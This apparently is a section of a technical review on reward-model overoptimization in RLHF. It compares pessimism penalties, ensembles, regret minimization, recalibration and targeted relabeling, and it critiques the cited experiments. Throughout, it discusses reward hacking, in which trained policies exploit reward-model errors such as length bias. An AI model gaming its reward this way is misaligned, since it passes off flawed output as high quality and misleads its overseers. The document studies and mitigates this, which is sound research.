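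Researchers should first apply ordinary shrinkage to the predictions, using noise levels estimated from separate data. If the predictions are still too high on average, and the error grows with distance from the status quo, then assuming a lower mean for distant outcomes is justified. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, researchers would need about 280 independent changes to have an 80% chance of detecting an average bias of half a point.

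The sample should resemble the changes that the system will propose. A study of accidents and random disruptions would probably find that most of them do harm, but that would be weak evidence about plans that competent people or AI systems had worked out in detail. The researchers would also have to guard against status quo bias when asking people about outcomes, perhaps by using the reversal test. Otherwise, they might mistake people's reluctance to change for evidence that the change was bad.

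Rare disasters are much harder to study. If researchers observed 300 unfamiliar outcomes and none was a disaster, they could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 1%. If each disaster loses 100 points, the right discount for an unfamiliar outcome could then be anywhere from zero to one point. Where a disaster could be far larger, no realistic number of past cases would be enough, so developers will have to rely on knowledge of how a particular plan might fail.

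Developers can't tell from a record of prediction errors how much risk to accept. Developers could ask the people who would live with the outcome which gambles they would take, and openly apply that attitude to risk when choosing among plans, without changing the estimates.

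## Penalizing rewards the model is unsure of

Developers can discount uncertain scores without first deciding whether unfamiliar outcomes are worse. Most methods for doing this have the same general form:

penalized score = score − λ × uncertainty,

where λ sets the size of the pessimism penalty. The methods differ mainly in how they measure uncertainty. Several of them improve the answers that training or best-of-N selects, and researchers often explain the improvement by saying that the penalty corrects overestimates of unfamiliar answers.

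### Why success doesn't reveal the average error

In the earlier example, the 10 unfamiliar answers had noisier scores than the 90 familiar ones (s = 2 instead of 0.5) but no average error, and the selected answer was worth about 1.3 on average. A penalty large enough to rule out the unfamiliar answers would leave the best-scoring familiar one, which is worth about 2.2. The penalty raises the selected answer's true value by about 0.9, even though the unfamiliar answers were not overestimated on average.

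A penalty can help even if the reward model underestimates unfamiliar answers. Suppose it scores them 1 point too low on average, with the same noise. An unfamiliar answer that scores 3 is then worth (3 + 1) / (1 + 2²) = 0.8 on average, while a familiar answer with the same score is worth 3 / (1 + 0.5²) = 2.4, so the developer should still choose the familiar answer.

A successful penalty therefore shows that, among high-scoring answers, those the reward model is unsure of tend to be worth less than familiar ones. This would happen if the model overestimated unfamiliar answers on average, but also if its scores for them were just noisier. Telling the two apart requires answers that were not selected for their scores.

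### The KL penalty

The most common penalty is the KL term described earlier. Its weight, τ, is called β here. Under the policy that maximizes the average penalized score, each answer's probability is its starting probability times exp(score / β), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1. With β = 1, if one answer scores 2 points more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of 7.4.

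The penalty for moving away from the starting policy has the same weight whether the reward model learned from thousands of similar answers or from none, because it contains no estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, add that the answers in the reward model's training data usually come from some other model, so the penalty doesn't keep the policy close to those answers. Staying close to the starting policy can also be a mistake when the reward model has good grounds for preferring something different.

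Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. It only made training settle closer to that policy, which had an effect like stopping the run early. They tested this with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, and warn that the result may depend heavily on the training settings.

Stopping early helps whenever the gold score would otherwise fall, whatever the cause, so the KL penalty's usefulness is not evidence about the reward model's average error on unfamiliar answers.

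### Disagreement among reward models

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons. The models differed only in the random starting weights of their final component and in the order of the training data. For each answer, the researchers combined the five scores in one of three ways:

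- the mean
- the minimum
- the mean − λ × the variance of the five scores.

Taking the minimum protects against an overestimate as long as at least one of the five models doesn't share it. The variance rule penalizes disagreement among the models, and λ sets how strongly. The mean is a useful control because it isn't pessimistic.

The policy had 1.4 billion parameters and most of the reward models had 44 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences supplied the true value. In some experiments, the researchers reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among people.

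With best-of-N and up to 12,500 answers per prompt, the ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average for single reward models, and by about 75% when the labels were noisy. The gold score never declined under the two pessimistic rules. It declined under the mean when the labels were noisy, but even then the mean did much better than a single model.

Much of the gain may therefore come from averaging. In the noise model used earlier, with s = 2 and N = 100, a single reward model selects an answer with an average true value of 1.12. Averaging five models with independent errors reduces the noise variance from 4 to 0.8 and raises that value to 1.87. This is a 67% improvement without any pessimism, in a setting where the reward models' errors average zero. Its closeness to the measured 75% is partly luck, since the real models' errors were not independent and a percentage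 gain in a gold score depends on where the score's zero is set.

The pessimistic rules had a clearer advantage over the mean in reinforcement learning. Coste and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for RLHF. When they trained the policy on the mean score with noisy labels, the variance among the five models grew to about 2.5 times its starting value. With the variance rule and λ = 0.1, it grew to only about 1.2 times. The policy trained on the mean was evidently moving toward answers the reward models disagreed on, and the penalty prevented most of this.

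Neither pessimistic rule fully prevented the gold score from declining in reinforcement learning. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented the decline with no noticeable loss of performance. With a single reward model, the KL weight had to be 20 times as large, and the final gold score was much lower. These comparisons are good evidence that penalizing disagreement protects against the overestimation that comes from selecting high-scoring answers, but they don't measure the average error, because the researchers evaluated only the answers that best-of-N selected or the trained policy produced.

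### Errors that every member shares

Disagreement between reward models shows only the part of their error that differs from model to model. Suppose five models all overrate long answers by about 2 points, and they score a long answer whose true value is 3 at 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2. The mean is 5.0, and even using the lowest score, 4.8, removes only a tenth of the overestimate.

Adding more reward models to an ensemble would not remove a bias they share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, a policy trained on its mean score approaches the policy that is best for the average reward model. That policy is also best for the true reward if the members' errors average out to zero, but if the members share a bias, it optimizes the biased reward.

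Eisenstein and colleagues studied how much the members of an ensemble differ. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, for a total of 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, continuing conversations with an assistant, and writing factually consistent news summaries.

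The models scored almost the same on ordinary test data. For Reddit summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 answers, they ranked a different answer first more than half the time.

The researchers also had other reward models score each winner. Models from the same pretraining run as the model that chose the winner rated it higher than models from different runs did. Fine-tuning the same language model repeatedly, as Coste and colleagues did, therefore produces ensemble members that share many errors. Ensembles with members from different pretraining runs worked better, but pretraining several models is expensive.

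Eisenstein and colleagues compared the policies using a larger reward model trained on the same data. Because its errors might resemble those of the smaller models, they also used a separate language model as a judge. Both types of ensemble outperformed single reward models. The researchers tried combining the ensemble members' scores using the mean, the median, the mean minus the standard deviation, and the minimum. The minimum performed worst.

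No ensemble removed the errors its reward models shared. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants overused stock formats. Optimization favored answers with these errors, and the errors persisted because all the reward models rewarded the same features.

The arbitrary constant in each model's scores for a prompt is also a problem for ensembles. Suppose two reward models rank every answer to a prompt identically, but the second scores each answer 10 points higher. The minimum is then always the first model's score, so the second model has no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero.

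### One formula for several penalties

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) shows that the ensemble rules are special cases or approximations of a single formula. The formula requires a reward model that gives a probability distribution over possible rewards for each answer. An ensemble's five scores can roughly approximate this distribution.

The derivation imagines an adversary who wants the answer to look bad:

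1. The reward model supplies a distribution p over the answer's reward r.
2. The adversary may replace p with any other distribution Q, but pays a cost of β × KL(Q ‖ p), which grows as Q moves away from p.
3. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach, counting both the average reward under Q and the cost.
4. The adversary's best choice is to reweight each possible reward by exp(−r / β), which makes low rewards more probable.

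The result is

effective reward = −β · log E[exp(−r / β)],

where E is the average over p. If p is a normal distribution, this simplifies to

effective reward = mean − variance / (2β).

With β = 1, consider a familiar response with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and an unfamiliar one with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.2. For the unfamiliar response, the adversary lowers the mean from 1.5 to 0.06 and pays a cost of 0.72, for a total of 0.78. The familiar response loses much less:

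| Response | Mean | Variance | Effective reward (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.955 |
| Unfamiliar | 1.5 | 1.44 | 0.78 |

The unfamiliar response has the higher mean reward, but the familiar one has the higher effective reward whenever β is below 1.35. With β = 10, the unfamiliar response still has the higher effective reward, 1.43 to 1.00.

This calculation doesn't show that the mean of 1.5 is too high. If the distribution is right, the unfamiliar response is worth half a point more on average, and the penalty leads the developer to reject it. The penalty helps only if the mean is too high for the responses that get selected, or if the developer dislikes risk for its own sake.

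The same mathematics can also raise a response's score when the reward model is unsure. Hahami and colleagues derive a second formula by treating the choice of answer as Bayesian inference with no adversary. The formula is β · log E[exp(r / β)], which equals mean + variance / (2β) for a normal distribution. It gives the familiar response 1.045 and the unfamiliar one 2.22. The researchers recommend the pessimistic version because they want to prevent errors from being exploited, so the minus sign is an assumption of the method and not a finding about reward models.

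The value of β determines which of the older rules the formula resembles. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 2 and the other two give it −2. The mean is 1.2, the variance is 2.56 and the minimum is −2.

| β | Exact effective reward | Mean − variance / (2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |

The exact formula approaches the mean of the ten scores as β grows and the minimum as β shrinks. The variance rule approximates it well when β is large. When β is small, the rule can give a value below the lowest of the ten scores, which no reweighting of those scores could produce.

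Hahami and colleagues suggest using the weight of the KL penalty as β, so that developers don't have to tune λ separately. This can produce very large penalties. A KL weight of 0.01 implies λ = 1 / (2 × 0.01) = 50, which is 500 times the λ of 0.1 that Coste and colleagues report for some of their PPO runs. Hahami and colleagues note that β and the KL weight serve different purposes and needn't be equal.

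The variance is also hard to estimate from a small ensemble. With five members, the estimate's typical relative error is about 71%. If the true variance of the unfamiliar response is 1.44, the estimate could easily be 0.42 or 2.46. The response's effective reward would then be 1.29 or 0.27 instead of 0.78, so whether it scores higher than the familiar response could depend on chance.

The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. It explains what each penalty assumes but provides no evidence about which assumption fits real reward models.

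### Penalizing atypical answers in best-of-N

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, present a penalty that needs only one reward model. It adapts a technique from reinforcement learning called curiosity, in which an agent gets a bonus for visiting states that a small network predicts badly. Their method, "caution", turns the bonus into a penalty:

1. Freeze the reward model and record its internal features after an early layer (the tenth, in most of their tests).
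2. Train a smaller network, the predictor, to reproduce those features for ordinary answers from the language model. This requires no human labels.
3. For each new candidate, measure the squared distance between the predicted features and the real ones. The distance should be small for typical answers and large for atypical ones.
4. Put the reward scores and the distances on a common scale, subtract λ × distance from each score, and keep the candidate with the highest result.

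The language model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the main reward model was a small one from the OpenAssistant project. The researchers measured true value by whether the final answer was correct. They trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They then tested it on new GSM8K problems, the harder MATH-500, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks outside mathematics. The table shows the share of selected answers that were correct.

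| Problems | Reward model alone, best N | Reward model alone, N = 512 | Caution alone, N = 512 | Both, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

With 512 candidates, adding caution to the reward model improved accuracy by 9.6 points on GSM8K, 1.6 on MATH-500 and 9.3 on BIG-Bench Hard. On GSM8K, caution also reduced the decline more than three methods that select less strictly by score, such as drawing the answer at random with higher-scoring answers more likely to be picked.

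The penalty has to reflect features that matter to the reward model. When the predictor learned to reproduce the output of a random network instead of those features, the best accuracy at N = 512 was only 74.9%. A predictor can also be too accurate. Larger predictors reproduced the features more accurately, but using them led to worse answers being selected, apparently because they also predicted the features of atypical answers well.

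The most informative column is the one for caution alone, which ignores the reward score and picks the most typical candidate. On the two harder sets, this method did better than the combination. It would do well whenever typical answers are more often correct, even if the reward model rated atypical answers accurately on average. Its success therefore shows that atypical answers were worse, but not that the reward model overestimated them.

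Some of the gain also comes from formatting. The prompt asked for the final number on a line with a special marker. Yu and colleagues explain that on easy problems, most candidates contain the right answer but some ignore this format, and caution filters those out. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong and badly formatted answer first out of 1,000, but with caution it fell to 996th.

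Their theorem shows that a penalty can work even when the reward model doesn't overestimate on average. In its simplified setting, an answer is a list of numerical features, some of which determine its true value. The reward model scores those features correctly but also responds to others that don't matter. The features follow a normal distribution centered on zero, so the irrelevant ones raise the score as often as they lower it. Unfamiliarity is measured by the size of the irrelevant features, and the average error is zero at every level of unfamiliarity.

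Plain best-of-N still tends to select answers whose irrelevant features happen to raise the score. Under the theorem's conditions, penalizing the size of those features increases the selected answer's true value on average, by an amount that grows at least in proportion to √log N. As N increases, the gap between the selected answer's true value and the best candidate's becomes negligible relative to the best candidate's value, which doesn't happen with plain best-of-N. The penalty also rejects answers that the reward model underrated, but those would rarely have had the highest score.

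Researchers could use the experiment's data to measure the average error directly. They would sample typical and atypical answers to the same problems, without regard to the answers' scores, and compare the errors on the two groups.

### Giving unsupported tokens the lowest value

The penalties so far apply to whole answers. Dai and colleagues' method, behavior-supported policy optimization, instead penalizes individual tokens that the test described earlier identifies as unsupported.

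PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final score from an unfinished answer. If a token leads to a better predicted outcome than expected, the algorithm makes that token more probable. Dai and colleagues change what the critic learns:

1. As the policy writes, the reward model checks every token against the probability threshold of 0.0001.
2. After an unsupported token, the critic's target is −15, which is lower than any score the reward model gives. All other targets follow the usual rule.
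3. The policy then learns from the critic as in ordinary PPO.

Suppose the critic predicts a final score of 4 for an unfinished answer. The predicted score rises to 5 with a supported next token and to 8 with an unsupported one. Ordinary PPO favors the unsupported token. The new rule counts that token as −15, so the policy learns to avoid it and prefer the supported one.

An ensemble's variance penalty lowers the score of every answer, including familiar ones, whereas Dai and colleagues' rule is meant to leave the values of supported tokens unchanged. They prove that, in an idealized version of the rule, the policy improves at every step until it is the best policy that uses only supported tokens.

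In the main experiments, the policy was Alpaca-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The gold model had 8 billion, and the three proxy reward models had 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion. The method reached the highest gold reward with all three proxies. The researchers compared it with five baselines:

- PPO with no penalty
- PPO with a KL penalty
- a version of PPO that holds the proxy reward near the level at which the gold reward had started to fall in trial runs
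- the minimum of four reward models
- the mean minus variance of four reward models.

With most baselines, the gold reward eventually fell while the proxy reward rose. With the new method, both kept rising, and its policies continued to write few unsupported tokens. The result also held when the researchers reversed 15% of the proxy's training labels and when they used a different dataset. It didn't depend much on the penalty value, which they varied from −10 to −25. The probability threshold mattered more, since training improved more slowly when it was 0.001 or 0.0000001.

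The ensembles did worse here than in the experiments by Coste and colleagues. With the variance rule, answers grew almost to the maximum length, as they did under ordinary PPO. The four reward models differed only in their random seeds, so a likely explanation is that they all rewarded length. Other differences, such as the larger policy, could also matter.

Dai and colleagues ran another experiment without a gold model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on a public preference dataset and used GPT-4o in place of human judges. The table shows how often each policy's answers beat those of the initial model.

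| Training method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Minimum of an ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| Lowest value for unsupported tokens | 57.5% | 61.5% |

After 158 steps, the new method beat the ensemble in 56.8% of direct comparisons and PPO alone in 63.1%. These are useful gains, though GPT-4o may share some of the reward model's preferences.

Dai and colleagues attribute the improvement to avoiding overestimates on unfamiliar answers. This explanation fits the runs with ordinary PPO, where unsupported tokens became much more common as the gold reward fell. But their accuracy test, described earlier, doesn't show whether the errors were overestimates or underestimates.

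The training method can't show the direction of the reward model's errors either, because it assigns the same low value after every unsupported token, whether the reward model would have overrated or underrated the finished answer. If the errors on unsupported answers were large but averaged zero, ordinary PPO would still find the overrated ones, and the rule would still prevent this. Training this way will also never reveal which unsupported answers were better than the reward model predicted.

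## Weighing what a penalty costs and when to recalibrate instead

A pessimism penalty lowers the score of every answer whose reward estimate is uncertain, including the good ones. Developers who can measure the reward model's error directly may be able to correct it without losing those good answers.

### Whether uncertain answers are worse

Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement between two reward models was almost uncorrelated with gold score among ordinary samples (−0.05) but strongly negatively correlated with it among responses from a policy trained to attack one of the models (−0.70). Disagreement therefore explained about 0.25% of the variation in gold score among the ordinary samples and 49% among the attack responses.

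The higher figure is largely due to the search, which favored responses that the other model scored low. Suppose the targeted model gives every response a score of 1. If the other model scores two ordinary responses 0 and 2, the disagreement is the same for both, though one is probably better. But if its scores for the attacking responses range from 0 to −6, more disagreement always means a lower score. The search also left out good responses that the models disagreed about.

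Bukharin and colleagues conclude that a penalty applied throughout training may add noise. In the noise model used earlier, with s = 0.5 and N = 100, the selected answer is worth 2.25. A penalty that has a variance of 0.25 across answers and is unrelated to both quality and error lowers this to 2.05. Applying the penalty only when disagreement is unusually high would avoid most of this loss.

But a correlation near zero doesn't prove that a penalty is useless. In the earlier example with 90 familiar and 10 unfamiliar answers, a penalty helped only because the unfamiliar scores were noisier. A better test would take answers with similarly high scores and check whether the uncertain ones are worth less.

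Uncertainty does predict mistakes in ranking. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) sorted pairs of answers from two benchmarks by a reward model's uncertainty and found that accuracy fell as uncertainty rose. As with confidence, this result doesn't show whether the model scored answers too high or too low. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares uncertainty methods, doesn't show this either. It measures errors in the upper and lower limits of predicted win rates separately, but the two errors are always equal because it counts every comparison in both directions.

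How well uncertainty estimates work also depends on the reward model and the data. *RewardUQ* finds that a reward model's size and the model it starts from matter most. It also finds that researchers had mostly adopted methods without comparing them thoroughly. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026), keeping only low-uncertainty samples generally made the predictions more accurate, but the ranking of existing methods varied between datasets. Developers therefore need to run the test on their own reward model.

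### Good answers that never get tried

A penalty also affects what developers can learn later. People who try an option because they overrate it discover their mistake, but those who avoid it because they underrate it never do. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and then avoided cold ones too. They showed that it biases learning against risky and novel alternatives.

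The bias appears even if people keep trying the option but do so less often. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which an option's payoffs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. The learner's final average has an expected value of −0.141 and is below zero 58.7% of the time.

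This happens because later outcomes dilute a bad start less than a good one. After a first average of +1, the expected final average is 2/12, or 0.17. After a first average of −1, it is −2/3, or −0.67. If the learner gave up completely after a bad start, the final average would be −0.235.

The same thing can happen when developers retrain a reward model on labels for the answers its policy writes. Suppose there are 100 unfamiliar kinds of answer, each worth 1 point, while the familiar answer is worth 0 and scores 0. The reward model scores half of the unfamiliar kinds at 3 and half at −1, so its average error is zero. The policy writes the kinds that score 3, people label them, and retraining lowers their scores to 1. The policy doesn't try the other 50 kinds unless what the reward model learns about one kind carries over to the rest. The average error is now −1, and the policy has found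 50 of the 100 improvements, whereas a penalty of 4 points on unfamiliar answers would have kept it from finding any.

This mechanism makes a reward model underestimate unfamiliar outcomes, the opposite of the common claim, but it depends on new labels. If developers never retrain the reward model, its overestimates persist too, and the policy keeps exploiting them.

Denrell proves that sampling an option more after a bad start biases the average upward, so collecting extra data on low-scoring options isn't a safe remedy. A Bayesian learner, who shrinks each estimate according to the amount of data, has no bias on average, though most such learners still end up with an estimate below the average they started from. Developers can reduce the problem by labeling a small random share of answers whatever their scores, but some of those answers will be bad. Denrell and March likewise warn that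 protections against rejecting good options too early make people more likely to persist with bad ones.

### Conservative training followed by reward hacking

Sahoo and colleagues argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that early caution can worsen later reward hacking, which means raising the reward by exploiting its flaws. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. They used β values of 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. β controls how closely the policy stays to its starting point, so the highest value is the most conservative.

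They then trained each policy further on school math problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward, and tracked how many answers were correct. They measured the damage by adding up the positive values, over the run, of the gap described earlier between proxy reward and accuracy, each relative to its starting value. The totals rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

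Three runs are too few to establish a trend. Chance alone would produce this order one time in six, so the reported p-value below 0.05 can't be right. The researchers also made the later-stage penalty proportional to β, so the runs differed in more than their early training.

The measure itself is a bigger problem. The least conservative policy was the one whose gap reached −3 million, probably because its starting batch had no correct answers. After such a start, any correct answer produces a huge negative gap, which the total counts as zero, so the policy could get a low total no matter how much it exploited the reward models.

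There is also little support for the proposed mechanism, in which conservative training makes a policy's answers less varied and so pushes them away from the reward models' training data. The three policies were almost equally random in their choice of tokens, and the most conservative one wrote answers slightly closer to the training data. The mathematical argument also shows that randomness rises with β, although the paper states that it falls. The reward models did disagree more about the conservative policies' answers, with an average standard deviation of 2.09 at the highest β and 1.80 at the lowest.

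Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only three values of β and one combination of models, and that the curve behind their recommended limit of about 1.08 fits its three points exactly by construction. A cautious start may well fail to prevent later reward hacking, because it doesn't correct the reward model that developers use afterwards, but this study is weak evidence that a cautious start makes the hacking worse.

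### Guarding against regret

Most pessimistic methods choose the policy whose worst possible outcome is best. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) proposes minimizing the worst possible regret instead. Regret is the difference in value between the chosen policy and the best policy under the true rewards.

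Suppose a reward model scores answers A, B and C at 3, 2 and 0, and the true rewards may differ from these scores by up to 2 points in total. The policy chooses how often to give each answer.

| Policy | Average score | Worst possible value | Worst possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A 75%, B 25% | 2.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| A 50%, B 50% | 2.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

A policy that protects the worst-case value chooses A and B equally often, ignoring the reward model's preference for A. A policy that minimizes regret still hedges against a mistake but chooses A three times as often as B. Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks the answers correctly, the regret-minimizing policy is at least as good as the other, even if the scores are wrong.

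In practice, their method adds a bonus to high-scoring answers that the policy rarely gives, and allows for larger errors as the policy moves away from its starting point. They tested it on a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, with a separate reward model as the gold model. The table shows the highest gold reward each method reached, averaged over five seeds. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt.

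| Method | Peak gold reward |
|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| Mean of an ensemble | 0.94 |
| Ensemble with a disagreement penalty | 1.00 |
| Penalty on unsupported tokens | 0.96 |
| Protecting the worst value | 0.79 |
| Minimizing regret, simpler version | 1.17 |
| Minimizing regret, full version | 1.43 |

The penalty on unsupported tokens did worse than plain PPO here, although it had done better in the experiments by Dai and colleagues. The ensemble's low result isn't evidence that its penalty hurt performance, because the same ensemble did slightly worse without the penalty. The clearest sign of excessive caution is the 0.79, since the method with that result used the same information about possible errors as the regret-based methods.

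Peak reward also favors methods without a penalty, because it assumes that developers stop training at the best moment. The simpler regret-based version did no better than PPO, so the advantage depends on details of the full version. Wang and colleagues tuned that version's settings with a stronger reward model. Regret minimization is a promising way to hedge while losing less performance, but it needs tests on larger models.

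### Correcting the scores

If a reward model overestimates a group of answers by a similar amount, developers can measure the average error on a random sample and subtract it. This works poorly if the error varies within the group. On the hard AIME problems described earlier, a process reward model overestimated the weakest solver's success by about 24 points and one of the strongest solvers' by about 51. Subtracting 37 points from every score would leave the weakest solver's estimate about 13 points too low and the stronger solver's about 14 points too high.

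Park and colleagues found that standard corrections, which apply one formula to all scores, often failed on AIME for this reason. They used quantile regression instead:

1. They estimated the chance of success for partial solutions to 500 other math problems, in the same way as in their tests.
2. They replaced the reward model's single output with several, including estimates of the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of that chance.
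3. They trained each output with a lopsided loss. For the 10% output, an overestimate costs nine times as much as an underestimate of the same size, so the best prediction is one that the true chance falls below only 10% of the time.

The 50% output replaces the original score. The 10% output is a cautious estimate, much like a score with a penalty, except that the data determine how cautious it is.

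Across the six solvers, the calibration error on AIME fell from between 24 and 51 points to 10 or less. Overestimates had accounted for at least 97% of the squared error, but afterwards their share ranged from about 17% to 91%, so the remaining errors no longer ran consistently in one direction. Some of this improvement is easy to get, because a score near zero is nearly always right for a solver that almost never succeeds. Park and colleagues point out that a model giving every problem the average success rate would have no calibration error. Developers should therefore also check that the new scores still distinguish good solutions from bad ones.

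If recalibration keeps the scores for a prompt in the same order, best-of-N still selects the same answer. Recalibration helps when developers compare scores across groups or treat them as probabilities. Park and colleagues used recalibrated scores to repeat their experiment on saving computation, with a maximum of 64 samples per problem. With the original scores, the weakest solver got about one try at each MATH500 problem and solved 23% of them. After recalibration, it used 64% of the allowed samples and solved 46%, close to the 48% it solved using every sample.

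The method needs answers that someone can check, and it can't add information that the reward model lacks. Ma and colleagues note that their correction, which learns a whole distribution of success rates, depends on how well the original model ranks solutions and is sensitive to differences between the training and test problems.

### Getting new labels where the model is unsure

Another option is to find out which uncertain answers are good. Xu and colleagues used a reward model that compares two answers directly, which avoids the arbitrary constant in ordinary scores. The model estimates its uncertainty from how far a pair is from the training data, and if the uncertainty is above a threshold, a stronger language model judges the pair instead.

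Pairs of answers were sent to a stronger judge when the reward model was uncertain about them, not whenever its predicted preference was close, because a close preference may only mean that people are divided over the two answers, and a stronger judge can't change that. With the same number of calls to the judge, sending it the uncertain pairs improved accuracy more than sending it random ones, and also produced better policies. A penalty would have lowered the score of every uncertain answer, while the judge could find that some were better than the familiar alternative. But the judge can have biases of its own, and it costs much more to run.

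Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 answers from their attacking policy to the training data and retrained the reward model. After two rounds, the attacks stopped working, and policies could train two to three times as long before their quality declined. The procedure took three times as much computing as ordinary RLHF. It also labeled every attacking answer as the worse one without human judgments, so it corrected only overestimates. Repeating it without also looking for good answers with low scores could teach a reward model to underrate unusual answers.

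### Choosing a remedy

These findings suggest the following procedure:

1. Measure the average error and the spread of errors on unfamiliar answers chosen without regard to their scores.
2. If the average is clearly different from zero, recalibrate, then check the result on a new sample.
3. If the spread is wide and the scores will be used for selection, shrink them toward the average. If there is too little data to estimate the noise, try a penalty, and keep it only if it raises the true value of the selected answers.
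4. Get new labels where a mistake would be expensive, and keep labeling a small random share of all answers.

Suppose a bank has a reward model for its customer-service assistant and tests it on 100 random answers from each of three unfamiliar groups. In each group, the true values have mean 0 and variance 1, and the model's errors are normally distributed and independent of those values. Scores for familiar answers have noise with standard deviation s = 0.5, so the best estimate of a familiar answer's value is its score divided by 1.25.

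| Group | Average error | Spread of errors | What to do | Best estimate for a score of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in Welsh | +0.03 | 0.5 | Treat like familiar answers | 2.4 |
| Answers about a new product | +0.1 | 2 | Shrink more strongly | 0.6 |
| Answers with long tables | +1.5 | 0.5 | Subtract 1.5, then treat like familiar answers | 1.2 |

The Welsh answers need no special correction. For the new product, the average error is +0.1 with a standard error of 0.2, so the true average could easily be zero. The bank could leave the new product's scores uncorrected if it used them only to track average quality, but a high score is weak evidence that a particular answer is good. The scores for long tables are consistently too high, and an ensemble might miss this if its members share the error.

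If the bank instead took 1.5 points off every unfamiliar answer, all three answers would score 1.5. It would then underrate the Welsh answer by 0.9 and overrate the answer about the new product by the same amount.
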